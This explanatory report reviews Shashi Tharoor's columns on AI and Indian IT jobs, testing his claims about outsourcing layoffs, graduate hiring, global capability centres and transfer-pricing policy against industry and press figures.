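# Shashi Tharoor's columns on artificial intelligence, jobs and inequality

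## What has Tharoor written about AI and work, and where?

Shashi Tharoor, an Indian politician, author and former United Nations diplomat, has written opinion columns alongside his other jobs for more than two decades. Between November 2025 and April 2026 he published three pieces that touch on artificial intelligence and work, each through a different outlet: a warning about India's software industry, a comic column about the jobs that will survive, and an upbeat essay on the Indian offices of multinational companies. Only the last was written for Project Syndicate, which commissions opinion columns and distributes them to newspapers and other outlets in many countries.

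Tharoor was the UN's under-secretary-general for communications and public information from 2002 to 2007. He then entered Indian politics with the Congress party, and since 2009 he has represented Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of the southern state of Kerala, in the lower house of parliament. From October 2012 to May 2014 he was a junior minister for human resource development, as the education portfolio was then called. This post is relevant because much of his answer to AI concerns what engineering colleges teach. He also chaired parliament's committee on communications and information technology from 2019 to 2022. He has held no government office since 2014 and makes his proposals on AI as an opposition MP.

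Tharoor's present brief is foreign policy. webindia123's *Parliamentary Standing Committees reconstituted* (2026) reported his reappointment as chair of the external affairs committee from 26 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Shashi Tharoor-led Parliamentary panel to discuss India-Pakistan relations* (2026) described him as a Congress MP and still the committee's chair on 19 November. Whether he is still an MP needs checking because the author note under his April 2026 column mentions his past offices and party membership but not his seat, so a reader could easily conclude that he had left parliament.

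### How a syndicated column travels

Tharoor has written for Project Syndicate since 2002. Its *Shashi Tharoor* page credited him with 202 commentaries in April 2025, eight of them from the preceding six and a half months.

A syndicate commissions a column and supplies it to other outlets, each of which publishes it under its own masthead on a day it chooses. For example, Asialink, a University of Melbourne centre concerned with Australia's dealings with Asia, published Tharoor's column *Can India become the world’s innovation capital?* (2026) among the "Insights" on its website on 8 April. Only the copyright line at the bottom, which names Project Syndicate, shows that Tharoor did not write it for Asialink.

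The Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star has reprinted Tharoor's Project Syndicate columns so often that it gave him a standing title, "Awakening India". The reprints can appear days after the originals. Project Syndicate dated "Indian Democracy's Moment of Truth" 13 March 2024, and The Daily Star's *Shashi Tharoor* page dates its reprint 18 March. "Does Pakistan Still Matter to India?" took twelve days, from 9 to 21 April. One column can therefore appear under several dates, and counting reprints as separate articles overstates how much he has written on a subject. The articles he writes directly for Indian outlets are also easy to mistake for Project Syndicate columns.

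### The pieces themselves

His most direct treatment of AI and jobs is "India's IT dream is at a crossroads", published in The Hindu, an Indian national daily, in November 2025. Tharoor argued that the old business of hiring engineers in bulk to work for foreign clients is obsolete, partly because of automation. Business Today's *Shashi Tharoor warns of ‘IT apocalypse’* (2025) quoted the article at length on 4 November. The phrase "IT apocalypse" may well be an editor's, since it appears in quotation marks in the headline but does not appear in any of the passages the magazine reproduced from Tharoor.

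The second piece, *The last jobs standing* (2026), is mostly a joke. It appeared in the 11 January 2026 issue of the news magazine The Week, where Tharoor wrote the column "Last Word" for a decade until he signed off in August 2026 with *India’s freedom, my ‘Last Word’* (2026). He opens with AI marching across the job market "like a caffeinated HR manager" and asks who will survive. His first candidate is the ayurvedic masseur, whose thumb has had decades of practice on Kerala's backs. His next is the air hostess, who has to calm a screaming toddler and then serve reheated palak paneer around passengers' elbows.

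The magazine's website gave the same column a much more earnest title, "The human touch: Five surprising jobs that AI can't replace", which on its own reads like careers advice. The column is comic and no basis for a forecast, but its serious idea is that touch and trust are harder to automate than work done at a screen. However, jobs like massage were never outsourced to Bengaluru, and the column's examples have little to do with the workers Tharoor had worried about two months earlier.

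The April 2026 column for Project Syndicate differs sharply in mood from the article in The Hindu. It is about global capability centres (GCCs), offices in India that multinationals own and staff themselves instead of buying the work from outsourcing firms. Tharoor presents AI mainly as something Indian engineers build and run, and he does not discuss workers losing their jobs to it. He writes that nearly 60% of these centres are investing heavily in agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, but he names no source for the figure.

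That column touches on inequality only indirectly, in remarks about social mobility and about prosperity reaching India's Tier-II and Tier-III cities, those below the largest metropolises. Tharoor lists six such cities as emerging hubs of high-value work and asks for public support for places like them. One of the six is Thiruvananthapuram, his own constituency, but neither the text nor the author note mentions the connection. An MP is entitled to argue for his city, but a reader in Melbourne would not learn from the column that he was doing so.

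No Project Syndicate column by Tharoor devoted to AI, jobs and inequality has been found. The closest title on the syndicate's lists from September 2024 to April 2025 is "Overworked India" (27 September 2024), in which, according to Project Syndicate's summary, he "proposes ways to address a toxic work culture". The titles on The Daily Star's page, which run from November 2021 to July 2024, are largely about Indian politics and foreign policy, and none is about AI. These lists don't cover the year between April 2025 and April 2026 or the months since, so he could have published a column on the subject in either period. He may well also have mentioned AI in passing in columns whose titles don't refer to it.

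In March 2024, Project Syndicate published a column on AI and Indian development by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, which some readers may misremember as Tharoor's. Rajagopalan (2024) described a growing threat to IT services and back-office jobs in India, where, by her figure, youth unemployment already exceeded 40%.

Tharoor has written about AI and work a few times, but it is not one of his causes. The broadcaster NDTV published twenty opinion articles by him between 12 September 2025 and 9 January 2026, on subjects including Kerala's mineral sands, the death of the film star Dharmendra and the "6-7" meme. None was about AI and jobs. Of the fifteen columns from January 2025 to February 2026 on The Week's *Shashi Tharoor* page, the comic one is the only one about AI. His October 2026 essay for the magazine Open, *New Rules for a World Without Rules*, is about world order and discusses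 the governance of AI as one of several global problems.

In order of date, the relevant pieces are these:

| Date | Title | Outlet | Genre and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2024 | "Overworked India" | Project Syndicate | Policy column on work culture, not on AI |
| November 2025 | "India's IT dream is at a crossroads" | The Hindu | Opinion article on the decline of the outsourcing model |
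| 11 January 2026 | "The last jobs standing" | The Week | Humorous column on jobs AI cannot do |
| April 2026 | "Can India become the world's innovation capital?" | Project Syndicate (Asialink reprint, 8 April) | Policy column on multinationals' centres in India |
| October 2026 | "New Rules for a World Without Rules" | Open | Essay on world order with a mention of AI governance |

### The industry he is writing about

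Indian IT outsourcing firms such as Tata Consultancy Services write and maintain software, or run office processes, for clients abroad. The industry grew on labour arbitrage, which means profiting from the gap between what a client pays for work and what the same work costs in a lower-wage country. Suppose a bank in Chicago would have to pay $60 an hour for a local programmer. An Indian firm charges $30, pays its programmer $10, and spends another $10 on offices, managers and equipment. The bank halves its bill and the firm keeps $10 an hour. To double its profit on those terms, the firm has to sell twice as many hours, which means hiring roughly twice as many programmers. In the passages that Business Today quoted, Tharoor called this "a digital assembly line".

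The industry took off after India opened up its economy in 1991. Kapoor and Zutshi write that companies in the United States and other rich countries designed the systems, while India supplied cheaper labour to work on them. Demand surged at the end of that decade because of the Y2K problem, the fear that older programs which stored years as two digits would fail in 2000. Companies needed a great deal of tedious code repaired before then. A 2017 Washington Post article, *The end of the line for Indian outsourcers*, credited that emergency with the outsourcing boom. It also put the industry's revenue at $150 billion and said that the industry faced an existential crisis, so talk of its end predates the current generation of AI.

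Tharoor writes that multinationals began opening global capability centres (GCCs) two decades ago to cut costs, using the same wage gap. By his account, they first gave the centres routine IT tasks and business processes, then more complex work, until some Indian teams were designing and building whole products. He says there are more than 1,800 centres, with nearly two million professionals in engineering, finance, legal work, design and research. His examples include Goldman Sachs in Bengaluru and Walmart's technology arm.

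An outsourcing firm earns the margin between what it bills its clients and what it pays its staff. A GCC's parent company pays the engineers' salaries directly and keeps whatever it saves. Both kinds of employer want many of the same graduates. If a foreign bank ends a contract with an outsourcing firm and opens its own centre in Hyderabad, the firm loses revenue and may cut staff, while the number of technology jobs in India hardly changes. Pessimism about outsourcing firms and optimism about GCCs can therefore both be reasonable, and Tharoor's articles of November 2025 and April 2026 are largely about different employers.

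Myers and Mozur of The New York Times report that the industry now employs more than six million people and has a value of nearly $300 billion, which they equate to more than 7% of India's gross domestic product. That value is about twice the 2017 figure. If it is annual revenue, as the comparison with GDP suggests, it comes to a little under $50,000 per employee. The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) also says that around six million Indians work in IT, and adds that they make up only about 1% of the workforce. The six million and Tharoor's two million very probably overlap, since many GCC employees are software engineers, so adding the two figures would count those people twice.

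Six million is a small number in India, where most workers will never write code for a foreign bank. But these jobs bring in a lot of money per worker, and many families pay for engineering degrees with them in mind.

They are also unusually exposed to generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request. The Economist counts software development and routine processes such as payroll, the staples of Indian outsourcing, among the tasks that AI is best placed to take over. Code is a form of text, and a computer can run it at once to see whether it works, so an AI system can try, fail and correct itself without waiting for a person. Payroll follows written rules and starts from records that are already digital. Outsourcing also made tasks easier to hand to software, because before a company could send a task from Chicago to Bengaluru, somebody had to write down exactly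 what it was, put the documents on a computer and make sure the worker never needed to be in the building. Myers and Mozur report on voice agents that already take job applicants through almost the entire hiring process, from résumé screening to orientation.

The way firms charge adds to the exposure. If an AI tool lets the programmer in the invented example finish in half the time, a client who pays by the hour owes half as much, so the Indian firm loses income by becoming more productive. Under a fixed price, the firm would keep the gain, at least until the client renegotiated. A GCC doesn't bill outside clients, so its parent company keeps the saving and decides whether to employ fewer people or give the same people more work. The underlying difficulty, which Rajagopalan raised in 2024, is that the much lower cost of Indian back-office staff is far less of an advantage against an AI assistant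 than against Western staff.

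## Does Tharoor think AI will end India's outsourcing jobs, and is he right?

Tharoor thinks AI is ending the practice of hiring engineers by the thousand and renting them out to foreign clients. He does not think it will end all the jobs, and by April 2026 he was writing about India as a place where multinationals employ engineers to invent things. So far he has been more accurate about the trend than about the numbers. The big outsourcing firms have largely stopped adding staff, but the half a million jobs he reported as at risk by March 2026 did not vanish. New graduates also seem to be having the hardest time, rather than the mid-career staff he was most worried about.

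### The argument of November 2025

In the passages of his article for The Hindu that Business Today quoted, Tharoor writes that outsourcing clients no longer need "armies of coders". They want cloud systems, cybersecurity and generative AI, and "fewer people who can do more". Automation has taken over many routine technical tasks, and economic uncertainty has made American and European companies careful about IT spending. A firm that makes its money by supplying staff in large numbers can therefore sell the services of fewer workers. Tharoor concludes that the old model of hiring in bulk is "obsolete".

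AI would have caused only some of the job losses Tharoor feared, even if they had all happened. Clients cut their budgets in any downturn. Tharoor also blames American immigration policy, according to SuperKalam's *India’s IT dream is at a crossroads* (2025), a summary of the article for people preparing for India's civil service exams. It mentions higher fees for the H-1B visa, which lets American employers bring in skilled foreign workers for a limited time. The fees push Indian firms to hire local workers abroad, with or without AI.

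He says the change in demand has exposed a "skill mismatch", in which firms have surplus staff and unfilled vacancies at the same time. Next IAS's *India’s IT Dream Is at a Crossroads* (2025) is another exam-coaching summary, and it mixes Tharoor's points with its own. It gives the example of people who manage mainframes, the big central computers that many banks still use. Suppose a bank that pays an outsourcing firm for forty of these people moves its records to a cloud service and asks for eight cloud specialists instead. The firm now has forty people it can't place and eight posts it can't fill. It can retrain some of the forty, but retraining someone who has fifteen years on mainframes and earns a manager's salary is expensive.

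This is why Tharoor expected the cuts to fall on experienced people. His unnamed insiders predicted few mass firings of campus recruits. They expected firms to make targeted layoffs in middle and senior management and in delivery roles, and to quietly leave some developer posts unfunded.

### The 3.2% at Tata Consultancy Services

His main example is Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services firm. Business Today paraphrases him as referring to its decision to cut around 3.2% of its workforce in India, mostly mid- and senior-level staff.

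The job cuts TCS announced in July 2025 were smaller. In a statement quoted by Eastern Eye, it said it would release about 2% of its global workforce over the year, "primarily in the middle and the senior grades". PTI's *TCS to lay off over 12 000 employees this year* (2025) put the number at 12,261 people.

The 3.2% is instead the net fall in TCS's worldwide staff, counting everyone who left for any reason minus everyone who joined. TCS had 613,069 employees at the end of June 2025 and 593,314 at the end of September, and Outlook Business' *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union Alleges Forced Resignations* (2025) gives that fall of 19,755 as 3.2%.

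TCS's head of human resources, Sudeep Kunnumal, told investors that the drop in headcount combined voluntary and involuntary departures. The Tribune's *TCS workforce count dips by 20000 in 2nd quarter* reports that he put the number of employees TCS had "released" at about 6,000. Storyboard18's *TCS to ‘release with care’ mid-level staff* quotes him as saying the company was "currently at one percent", which matches that figure.

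The rest could plausibly be ordinary turnover. Outlook Business puts voluntary attrition in TCS's IT services business at 13.3% over the previous twelve months. In a workforce of 613,000, that is about 80,000 resignations a year, or 20,000 a quarter, so TCS could shrink by 3% in three months just by not replacing people who quit. NITES, a union, alleges that managers forced people to resign, and argues that a falling attrition rate doesn't fit with a wave of voluntary departures. If NITES is right, the figure of 6,000 is too low.

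In either case, TCS never decided to cut 3.2% of its Indian staff. The mistake is probably Tharoor's and not the magazine's, since SuperKalam's summary also describes TCS as announcing layoffs of nearly 20,000 in one quarter. It doesn't invalidate his argument, because a firm that stops replacing employees who leave is also shrinking. But it made a drop that the company attributes mostly to turnover look like a mass layoff.

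### Half a million jobs by March

Tharoor cited an estimate from "the industry" that close to 500,000 jobs were at risk, but he didn't name anybody. That is about one in twelve of the roughly six million jobs. The article came out less than five months before the fiscal year ended on 31 March 2026.

That would have been very fast. Only a month earlier, NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, had warned in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) that the technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031, or create up to 4 million, depending on what India did. Spread evenly, the losses would come to fewer than 300,000 jobs a year, while Tharoor's insiders expected well over that number to go before the spring.

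Industry headcounts don't show a loss of 500,000 jobs. Nasscom, the industry's association, estimated in February 2026 that the workforce had grown by 2.3% over the fiscal year (*India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling*, 2026). DQIndia's *Nasscom outlook* reports a net gain of 135,000 jobs, from 5.82 million to 5.95 million. If 500,000 jobs had disappeared that year, employers would have had to create about 635,000 new ones to produce that gain. The exact gain should be treated with some caution, because Nasscom represents the companies and made its estimate five weeks before the year closed. But it is very unlikely to have missed a loss of half a million jobs.

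The outsourcing giants did worse than the industry as a whole. TCS finished the year with 584,519 staff, 23,460 fewer than it started with, according to Subimal Bhattacharjee, a policy adviser on digital technology, in NDTV's *Age Of The Pink Slip*. He also writes as if TCS had announced its cut of 12,200 jobs in the summer of 2026, but that cut was announced in July 2025, and adding it to the year's fall would count the same people twice. About 8,800 of the year's losses came after September, in the half-year that contains Tharoor's deadline. If the whole industry had shrunk at the same rate in those six months, it would have lost around 90,000 jobs.

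The Chakkar's *Could AI usher in the advent of Universal Basic Income for India?* reports that the five largest firms "hired" only 17 employees between April and December 2025, against 17,764 in the preceding year. Companies with hundreds of thousands of staff hire more than 17 people in nine months, so these must be net figures. The other four firms apparently added about as many people as TCS shed. Headcount growth at the five firms has stopped, a dramatic change for an industry used to recruiting on a vast scale, but employment there has not collapsed.

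The forecast can be read more generously, because "at risk" doesn't mean "lost" and Tharoor explicitly included posts that would go unfunded without anyone being fired. A rough estimate of those posts starts from Nasscom's expectation that revenue would rise by 6.1%. If headcount had risen as fast, the industry would have added about 355,000 people instead of 135,000. The gap of 220,000 is less than half of Tharoor's 500,000, even though it covers a full year and every cause of higher revenue per worker, including price rises. But no outcome could disprove a claim that jobs are "at risk". The figure is still in circulation, with a longer deadline. Bhattacharjee's NDTV article repeats it without naming anyone, as a possible loss over two to three years.

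### The graduates

Firms have not, on the whole, fired their campus recruits. They have hired far fewer of them to begin with.

The Economist concluded in August 2026 that India's IT sector was surviving AI, but that it was making life harder for many graduates. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reported in October that the biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer of them. The following month Rajesh Nambiar, president of the industry lobby Nasscom, warned that graduates may struggle to get into the industry as AI takes over basic programming and software testing. Nikkei Asia carried the warning, and IT之家's *印度IT行业领袖警告：AI或致应届毕业生更难进入科技行业* (2026) relayed it in Chinese. In February, when Nasscom published its headcount estimate, Nambiar had been pleased that the industry was still a net employer, as The Pioneer's *India FY26 tech revenues grow 6.1%, says Nasscom* reported. Both statements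 can be true, because a workforce can grow a little while taking in fewer beginners.

Outsourcing firms used to hire graduates who weren't much use at first, train them, and move them up. In an opinion article for The Pioneer, *AI and the vanishing first job* (2026), Ravi Pokharna argues that firms need fewer beginners for the same output because experienced developers work faster with AI assistants and software agents handle most routine customer queries. "The layoffs may not come, but the offer letters may come more slowly," he writes. He also cites research by Anthropic and by Stanford economists which found that hiring of younger workers had slowed in occupations exposed to AI, without a large rise in unemployment there.

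Bhattacharjee says in the NDTV piece that Infosys, Cognizant and Accenture keep postponing new recruits' joining dates. These graduates have offer letters but no jobs, and nobody counts them as laid off. Cognizant's India chairman, Rajesh Varrier, is more optimistic in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026) ("freshers" is the Indian term for new graduates). Varrier may be right about what the jobs will involve, but that is little evidence of how many there will be.

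A white paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, a leading engineering institute, leaves that question open. It argues that AI can change what junior employees do even where it doesn't eliminate their roles, according to webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026). Deshmukh's *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘* (2026) gives more detail. Resetting passwords, checking simple contracts and writing boilerplate code were dull, but juniors learned judgement from doing them. Firms could instead have juniors supervise AI and correct its mistakes, or they could hire fewer juniors. According to the paper, nobody knows yet which they will do. If they hire fewer, they may run short of experienced people later, as industry experts warned CNA.

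Active technology openings in June 2026 were at a 28-month low and 17% below a year earlier, according to 虎嗅网's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), a Chinese compilation that includes a Financial Times report by Chris Kay.

Other work is safer, though it may not appeal to engineering graduates. Tharoor joked in January 2026 that masseurs and cabin crew would be among the last people employed. Pokharna makes a similar point seriously. He notes that 43% of Indian workers are in agriculture and another 12% in construction, and that AI won't take over physical work such as pouring concrete any time soon. But he thinks India's growth has depended on moving educated young people into offices, and graduates were already doing badly before AI arrived. Their unemployment rate is 11.2%, against 3.1% overall.

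### How much of this is AI?

The timing suggests that AI didn't cause a good part of the fall in hiring. Outlook Business' *TCS Layoffs Signal Collapse of IT Sector’s Traditional Talent Pyramid* traces the plunge in graduate hiring to 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes the cuts in entry-level jobs to overhiring during the pandemic as well as to automation, amid a global slowdown. Comparisons with the pandemic peak therefore exaggerate the damage AI has done.

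TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, denied that AI was behind the 2025 job cuts and blamed a skills mismatch, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Shares Fall 2% As Firm Announces Job Cuts in FY26*. TCS has reasons to be careful about what it says, because it sells AI services to nervous clients. But *TCS layoffs and the ghosts of past*, a newsletter from the stockbroker Zerodha, finds the denial believable because many of those who lost their jobs were project managers with ten to twenty years' experience, who assigned tasks, reassured clients and moved people between projects. If AI had been the main cause, one would expect junior coders to go first.

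The best evidence that AI is holding down hiring is that revenue has grown while headcount has not, since weak demand should make both stagnate. Zerodha's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model* quotes HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, as saying that the company's revenue had grown by 4–5% over the last couple of years while its headcount had not grown. Tharoor called the link between revenue and headcount obsolete, and here he looks right. But some of the gain in revenue per employee may have another cause. Outsourcing firms keep a "bench" of paid staff who are waiting for a project, and the bench is shrinking, according to Outlook Business. Shrinking it raises revenue per employee without any AI, but only until the bench is empty.

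In February 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* reported that the industry faced tepid demand and the threat of AI, but that TCS, Infosys and HCLTech had signalled better demand for the fiscal year starting in April. In the first quarter of that year, those three firms and Wipro cut a net 9,100 people, according to Bhattacharjee's NDTV article. Weak demand is a less convincing explanation for these cuts, although the demand signalled in February may not have led to signed contracts by June. None of these sources estimates how many jobs were lost to each cause. The most likely explanation is that over-hiring and cautious clients caused most of the slowdown up to 2025, and that AI's share has been growing since.

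### The multinationals' own centres

In his April 2026 column for Project Syndicate, Tharoor argues that multinationals' global capability centres (GCCs) have outgrown routine work. He writes that a product conceived in Silicon Valley can be built in Bengaluru, tested in Hyderabad and secured in Pune within days, and he thinks this speed now matters more than low wages.

Tharoor gives no source for his totals for centres and staff, or for his claim that nearly 60% of the centres are investing heavily in agentic AI. Nasscom's February release supports the general direction, describing centres as moving "from scale to strategic ownership", but it gives no count of centres or staff and doesn't mention agentic AI. The 60% figure is the weakest of the three, because "investing heavily" is vague and, without a source, readers can't tell who answered the question or how they understood it.

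The column doesn't contradict the November article, because they are largely about different kinds of employer, and the success of one kind can hurt the other. Finshots' *Is this the end of the Indian IT Industry?* already described in-house hubs as a challenge to the outsourcers in July 2025.

Tharoor describes a skill mismatch in both pieces. In November he wrote that experienced workers lacked the skills clients wanted, and in April that multinationals were bidding up wages for rare specialists in fields such as AI security and cloud architecture. Both pieces describe the same shortage, which implies, though he doesn't say so, that the centres can't provide many jobs for the people he worried about in November. A project manager laid off by TCS is unlikely to be a strong candidate for a job in quantum-resistant cryptography, another specialism Tharoor lists.

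The larger gap in the April column is that it doesn't consider what agentic AI might do to the centres' own staff. Tharoor treats the technology as proof of how advanced the centres are, and says it already runs supply chains and secures financial networks. People used to do much of that work, some of them presumably in these same offices. Pokharna counts the centres among the employers whose core tasks AI now performs. But Bhattacharjee says they are still adding staff, and the 2026 figures don't show them shrinking overall.

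Some multinationals have made deep cuts, though. Oracle laid off staff in India in March 2026, shortly before Tharoor's column appeared. DT Next's *Help IT employees help themselves* puts the number at 12,000, or 40% of its Indian workforce, while a union quoted in a Financial Times report, translated by 虎嗅网, says about 10,000. DT Next links the cuts to Oracle's shift to investing in AI hardware. On that account, these people lost their jobs partly because Oracle wanted the money for AI, which can happen however good their work is. 虎嗅网 also mentions former Oracle staff whose new jobs pay a quarter of what they used to earn.

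Visa began cutting about 2,600 jobs worldwide in July 2026, including many in India, its biggest technology base outside the United States. It said AI was only one of several reasons. Employees told reporters that one Indian team of 28 had lost ten people. By early August, according to the NDTV article, the cuts had reached vice-presidents, senior directors and engineering leads. By Tharoor's account of the centres, senior staff like these should have been the safest.

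## What does he want done, whom would it help, and who responded?

Tharoor wants India to teach its engineers newer skills and to make it easier for multinationals to open offices there. Graduates with scarce technical skills and the companies that hire them would gain most. He offers people who lose their jobs nothing beyond training. The central government had announced much of the tax change he wanted two months before he asked for it, and some states already had incentives for such offices. Outlets in several countries ran his columns, but hardly anyone seems to have responded to them.

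### Training engineers

In the November article, as Business Today reported, Tharoor urged engineering colleges to overhaul their curricula. He put the number of engineering graduates at four lakh (400,000) a year and said they need "AI, cloud computing, blockchain, and product thinking skills". Product thinking means working out what software should do and for whom, whereas the old outsourcing job was to write what the client specified. In April he also called for partnerships between industry and universities, retraining for lecturers, and incentives for companies to train staff "at scale". He doesn't say how big the incentives should be or who would pay for them.

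He also wants to retrain lecturers, because a new syllabus is of little use if they have never worked with the technology in it. In a partnership, a company can lend a college its engineers and take students on placements. Incentives can help because companies, though they already need skilled staff, will train too few people if they expect other employers to hire them away. An outsourcing firm might spend 300,000 rupees teaching a programmer cloud architecture, only for a foreign bank's centre nearby to hire her at a higher salary. A grant or tax credit can offset some of that risk, but it can also waste public money on courses that companies would have run anyway.

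These measures would help students more than the experienced staff Tharoor was most worried about in November. A new undergraduate syllabus would not help a 45-year-old project manager. Company training could, but a firm has little reason to retrain somebody it is about to let go. Curriculum reform is also slow, since students who start a revised four-year degree in mid-2027 will graduate in 2031.

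The government also trusts skills to protect workers' livelihoods. At a national skills convocation in November 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that skilled people would be able to earn a living despite AI, according to The New Indian Express' *'No one can take away livelihood of skilled people'* (2026). He also said that students at Industrial Training Institutes, which teach trades, deserve the same respect as those at the elite engineering institutes. Tharoor's columns, by contrast, are almost entirely about engineers.

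### Tax and permits for multinationals

Tharoor's other proposals are for multinationals' global capability centres (GCCs). He wants a dedicated single-window clearance system, in which a company makes one application and a single office collects the permits from all the departments. This saves time only if that office can make the departments respond; otherwise, it gives the company one more office to deal with.

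He also wants simpler transfer-pricing rules, which govern the prices that parts of a multinational charge each other. A GCC typically has one customer, its parent company, so no market sets the price of its work. But that price determines how much of its profit the group reports in India. The rules require the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on. Nobody can observe that price, so companies and tax officers can argue about it for years.

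Under a "safe harbour", the tax department agrees in advance not to question the prices a company charges its overseas parent for IT services, provided the company shows a profit of at least 15.5% on them (The Federal, 2026). The government announced that rate in its budget of 1 February 2026. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the margin is a percentage of costs, and it had been 17% or 18% for software and office services and 24% for contract research. A research centre that costs 200 crore rupees a year to run (a crore is ten million) would have had to declare a taxable profit of 48 crore at the old margin. At the new one it would declare 31 crore, which is more than a third less.

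The budget also raised the limit on qualifying transactions from 300 crore rupees to 2,000 crore, or about $220 million by KPMG's conversion. India TV (2026) reported that an automated system would approve applications without a tax officer examining them.

In his column two months later, Tharoor asks India to rationalise its transfer-pricing rules and offer predictable safe harbours for research. He doesn't mention that the government had just announced much of both, so a foreign reader would not have learned from him that the work had started. He may have wanted more, since the largest centres are still over the limit and a later budget could raise the margin again.

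ANI's *India Poised to Become Global Office Space Hub* (2026) reports that by July, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, was calling the tax changes "significant" and saying it was time to start measuring their results. It was therefore too early to say whether they had brought in extra centres. ANI's account of the speech doesn't mention a national single window or the National GCC Policy Framework, which Tharoor had called "a promising start" in April, and it is unclear whether either has progressed.

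State governments have done more. Business Standard's *Uttar Pradesh Global Capability Centres Policy, 2024* (2026) explains that the state's policy offers the centres financial and administrative support. Maharashtra issued the detailed rules for its 2025 policy in August 2026. Prokerala's *Maharashtra approves operational guidelines for Global Capability Centre Policy 2025* reports that the policy's incentives are only for offices that serve their own parent or group companies, which excludes outsourcing firms with outside clients. ANI also lists schemes in Karnataka, Tamil Nadu, Madhya Pradesh and Gujarat to attract employers to smaller places. The Uttar Pradesh and Maharashtra policies are older than Tharoor's column, so it can't have inspired them.

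Tharoor proposes capital subsidies, infrastructure guarantees and better urban planning for Tier-II and Tier-III cities. A sensible argument for subsidising the first few employers is that a cybersecurity specialist won't want to move to Indore for the only suitable employer in town, and an employer won't want to open there until it can find specialists. The danger is that two states compete to subsidise a multinational for a centre it would have opened in India anyway.

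Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman wants the centres to spread out too. In Prokerala's *India's next wave of GCC growth to extend beyond metros* (2026), she names Varanasi (the prime minister's constituency), Chandigarh, Visakhapatnam, Tiruchirappalli and Mysuru as possible sources of future breakthroughs. None of the five is among Tharoor's six, which include his own constituency.

### Who gains within India?

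On inequality, Tharoor writes in the April column that jobs at the centres pay far more than traditional service jobs, that the centres are "accelerating social mobility", and that their spread to smaller cities has produced "a more balanced economic map of India".

The last claim is premature. Sitharaman said in July that the first 2,000 centres were largely in metropolitan areas, and she described smaller cities as the next phase. Tharoor is right that some smaller cities have attracted this kind of work, but he treats what the government still calls a plan as already achieved.

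The claim about pay is plausible, but not many people can benefit. Indian colleges and universities produce roughly eight to ten million graduates a year, while the centres have created nearly two million jobs in two decades. If the centres expanded by 10% a year, they would add about 200,000 jobs annually, or one for every forty to fifty new graduates. That would be one for every two of the engineering graduates Tharoor counted in November. The centres could therefore greatly improve engineers' prospects while making little difference to anyone else.

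The number of centres has grown since he wrote. *India's GCC Ecosystem Drives Innovation-Led Growth* (IANS, 2026) cites an official count in June 2026 of over 2,100, with revenue of nearly $100 billion. This doesn't change the comparison much, because The Economist's figures imply a national workforce of around 600 million, and two million workers are a third of one percent of that.

Tharoor also doesn't show that the high pay brings social mobility, because he gives no evidence about the family backgrounds of the staff. A farmer's daughter who becomes a chip designer has moved up a long way, but the son of two Bengaluru engineers who does the same has stayed roughly where he was.

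He also lists "wage inflation" among the risks to the centres. For the engineers, this means a pay rise, which is part of the mobility he praises a few paragraphs earlier. Training more specialists would open these jobs to more people but hold down pay, so it would help employers and newcomers more than the engineers already employed. The boost to local property markets that he welcomes similarly helps people who own homes in Kochi and hurts those who rent.

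Most Indian workers are far removed from any of this. *AI won’t create India’s jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026), from Ashoka University's Isaac Centre for Public Policy, says that middle-skill openings are getting scarcer, that many new jobs are in low-productivity farming or informal services, and that AI widens the existing skills divide. The centre wants AI training too, but alongside productive jobs outside farming. A policy paper by the EGROW Foundation goes further and says that the sectors employing the most vulnerable workers face the highest risk of automation. Its table doesn't really support this, since it puts the risk at 40–55% for domestic and informal work and 65–75% for IT and other services. The table's low rating of opportunity for informal workers is more worrying.

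Tharoor proposes no income support or redistribution in the April column, and in the passages of the November article that Business Today reproduced, the only remedies he offers for lost jobs concern skills. In The Week's *The human touch* (2026), the comic column from January, he expects machines to replace chauffeurs and bank tellers, and asks readers to "celebrate and protect" work that depends on touch, trust and tact, but doesn't say how to protect it. He comes closest to discussing people who lose out in a May 2026 column for Project Syndicate, *India’s New Globalisation Raj*, but there he is writing about farmers and trade, and says that India has to balance "protecting vulnerable agrarian livelihoods" against the creative destruction of global competition. He may have supported help for displaced workers elsewhere, for instance in parliament, but it isn't part of his argument in these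 columns.

### Between countries

Tharoor writes about India's position, not about whether AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In April he wanted India to turn its advantages into "a lasting global lead", and in May he predicted that it could export much of the world's digital architecture. If he is right, India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, will catch up with richer countries. That would reduce global inequality considerably, but it would not necessarily help Nepal or Bangladesh.

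India may also keep less of the gain than he implies. He writes that the centres have "end-to-end ownership", but the Indian teams are responsible for a project, while the parent company normally owns the product. T.K. Arun, a former editor at the Economic Times, had raised this objection three months earlier. Arun (2026), in *Global Capability Centres*, welcomed the decent jobs but complained that Indian graduates were creating intellectual property for foreign firms.

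The safe harbour that Tharoor favours sets a centre's taxable profit as a percentage of its costs, so the research centre in the example above can declare 31 crore rupees whether its invention earns the parent company nothing or 5,000 crore a year. Most of the profit from a valuable invention can therefore end up abroad, though India still gets the salaries, the income tax on them and the experience, which some engineers will use to start their own companies.

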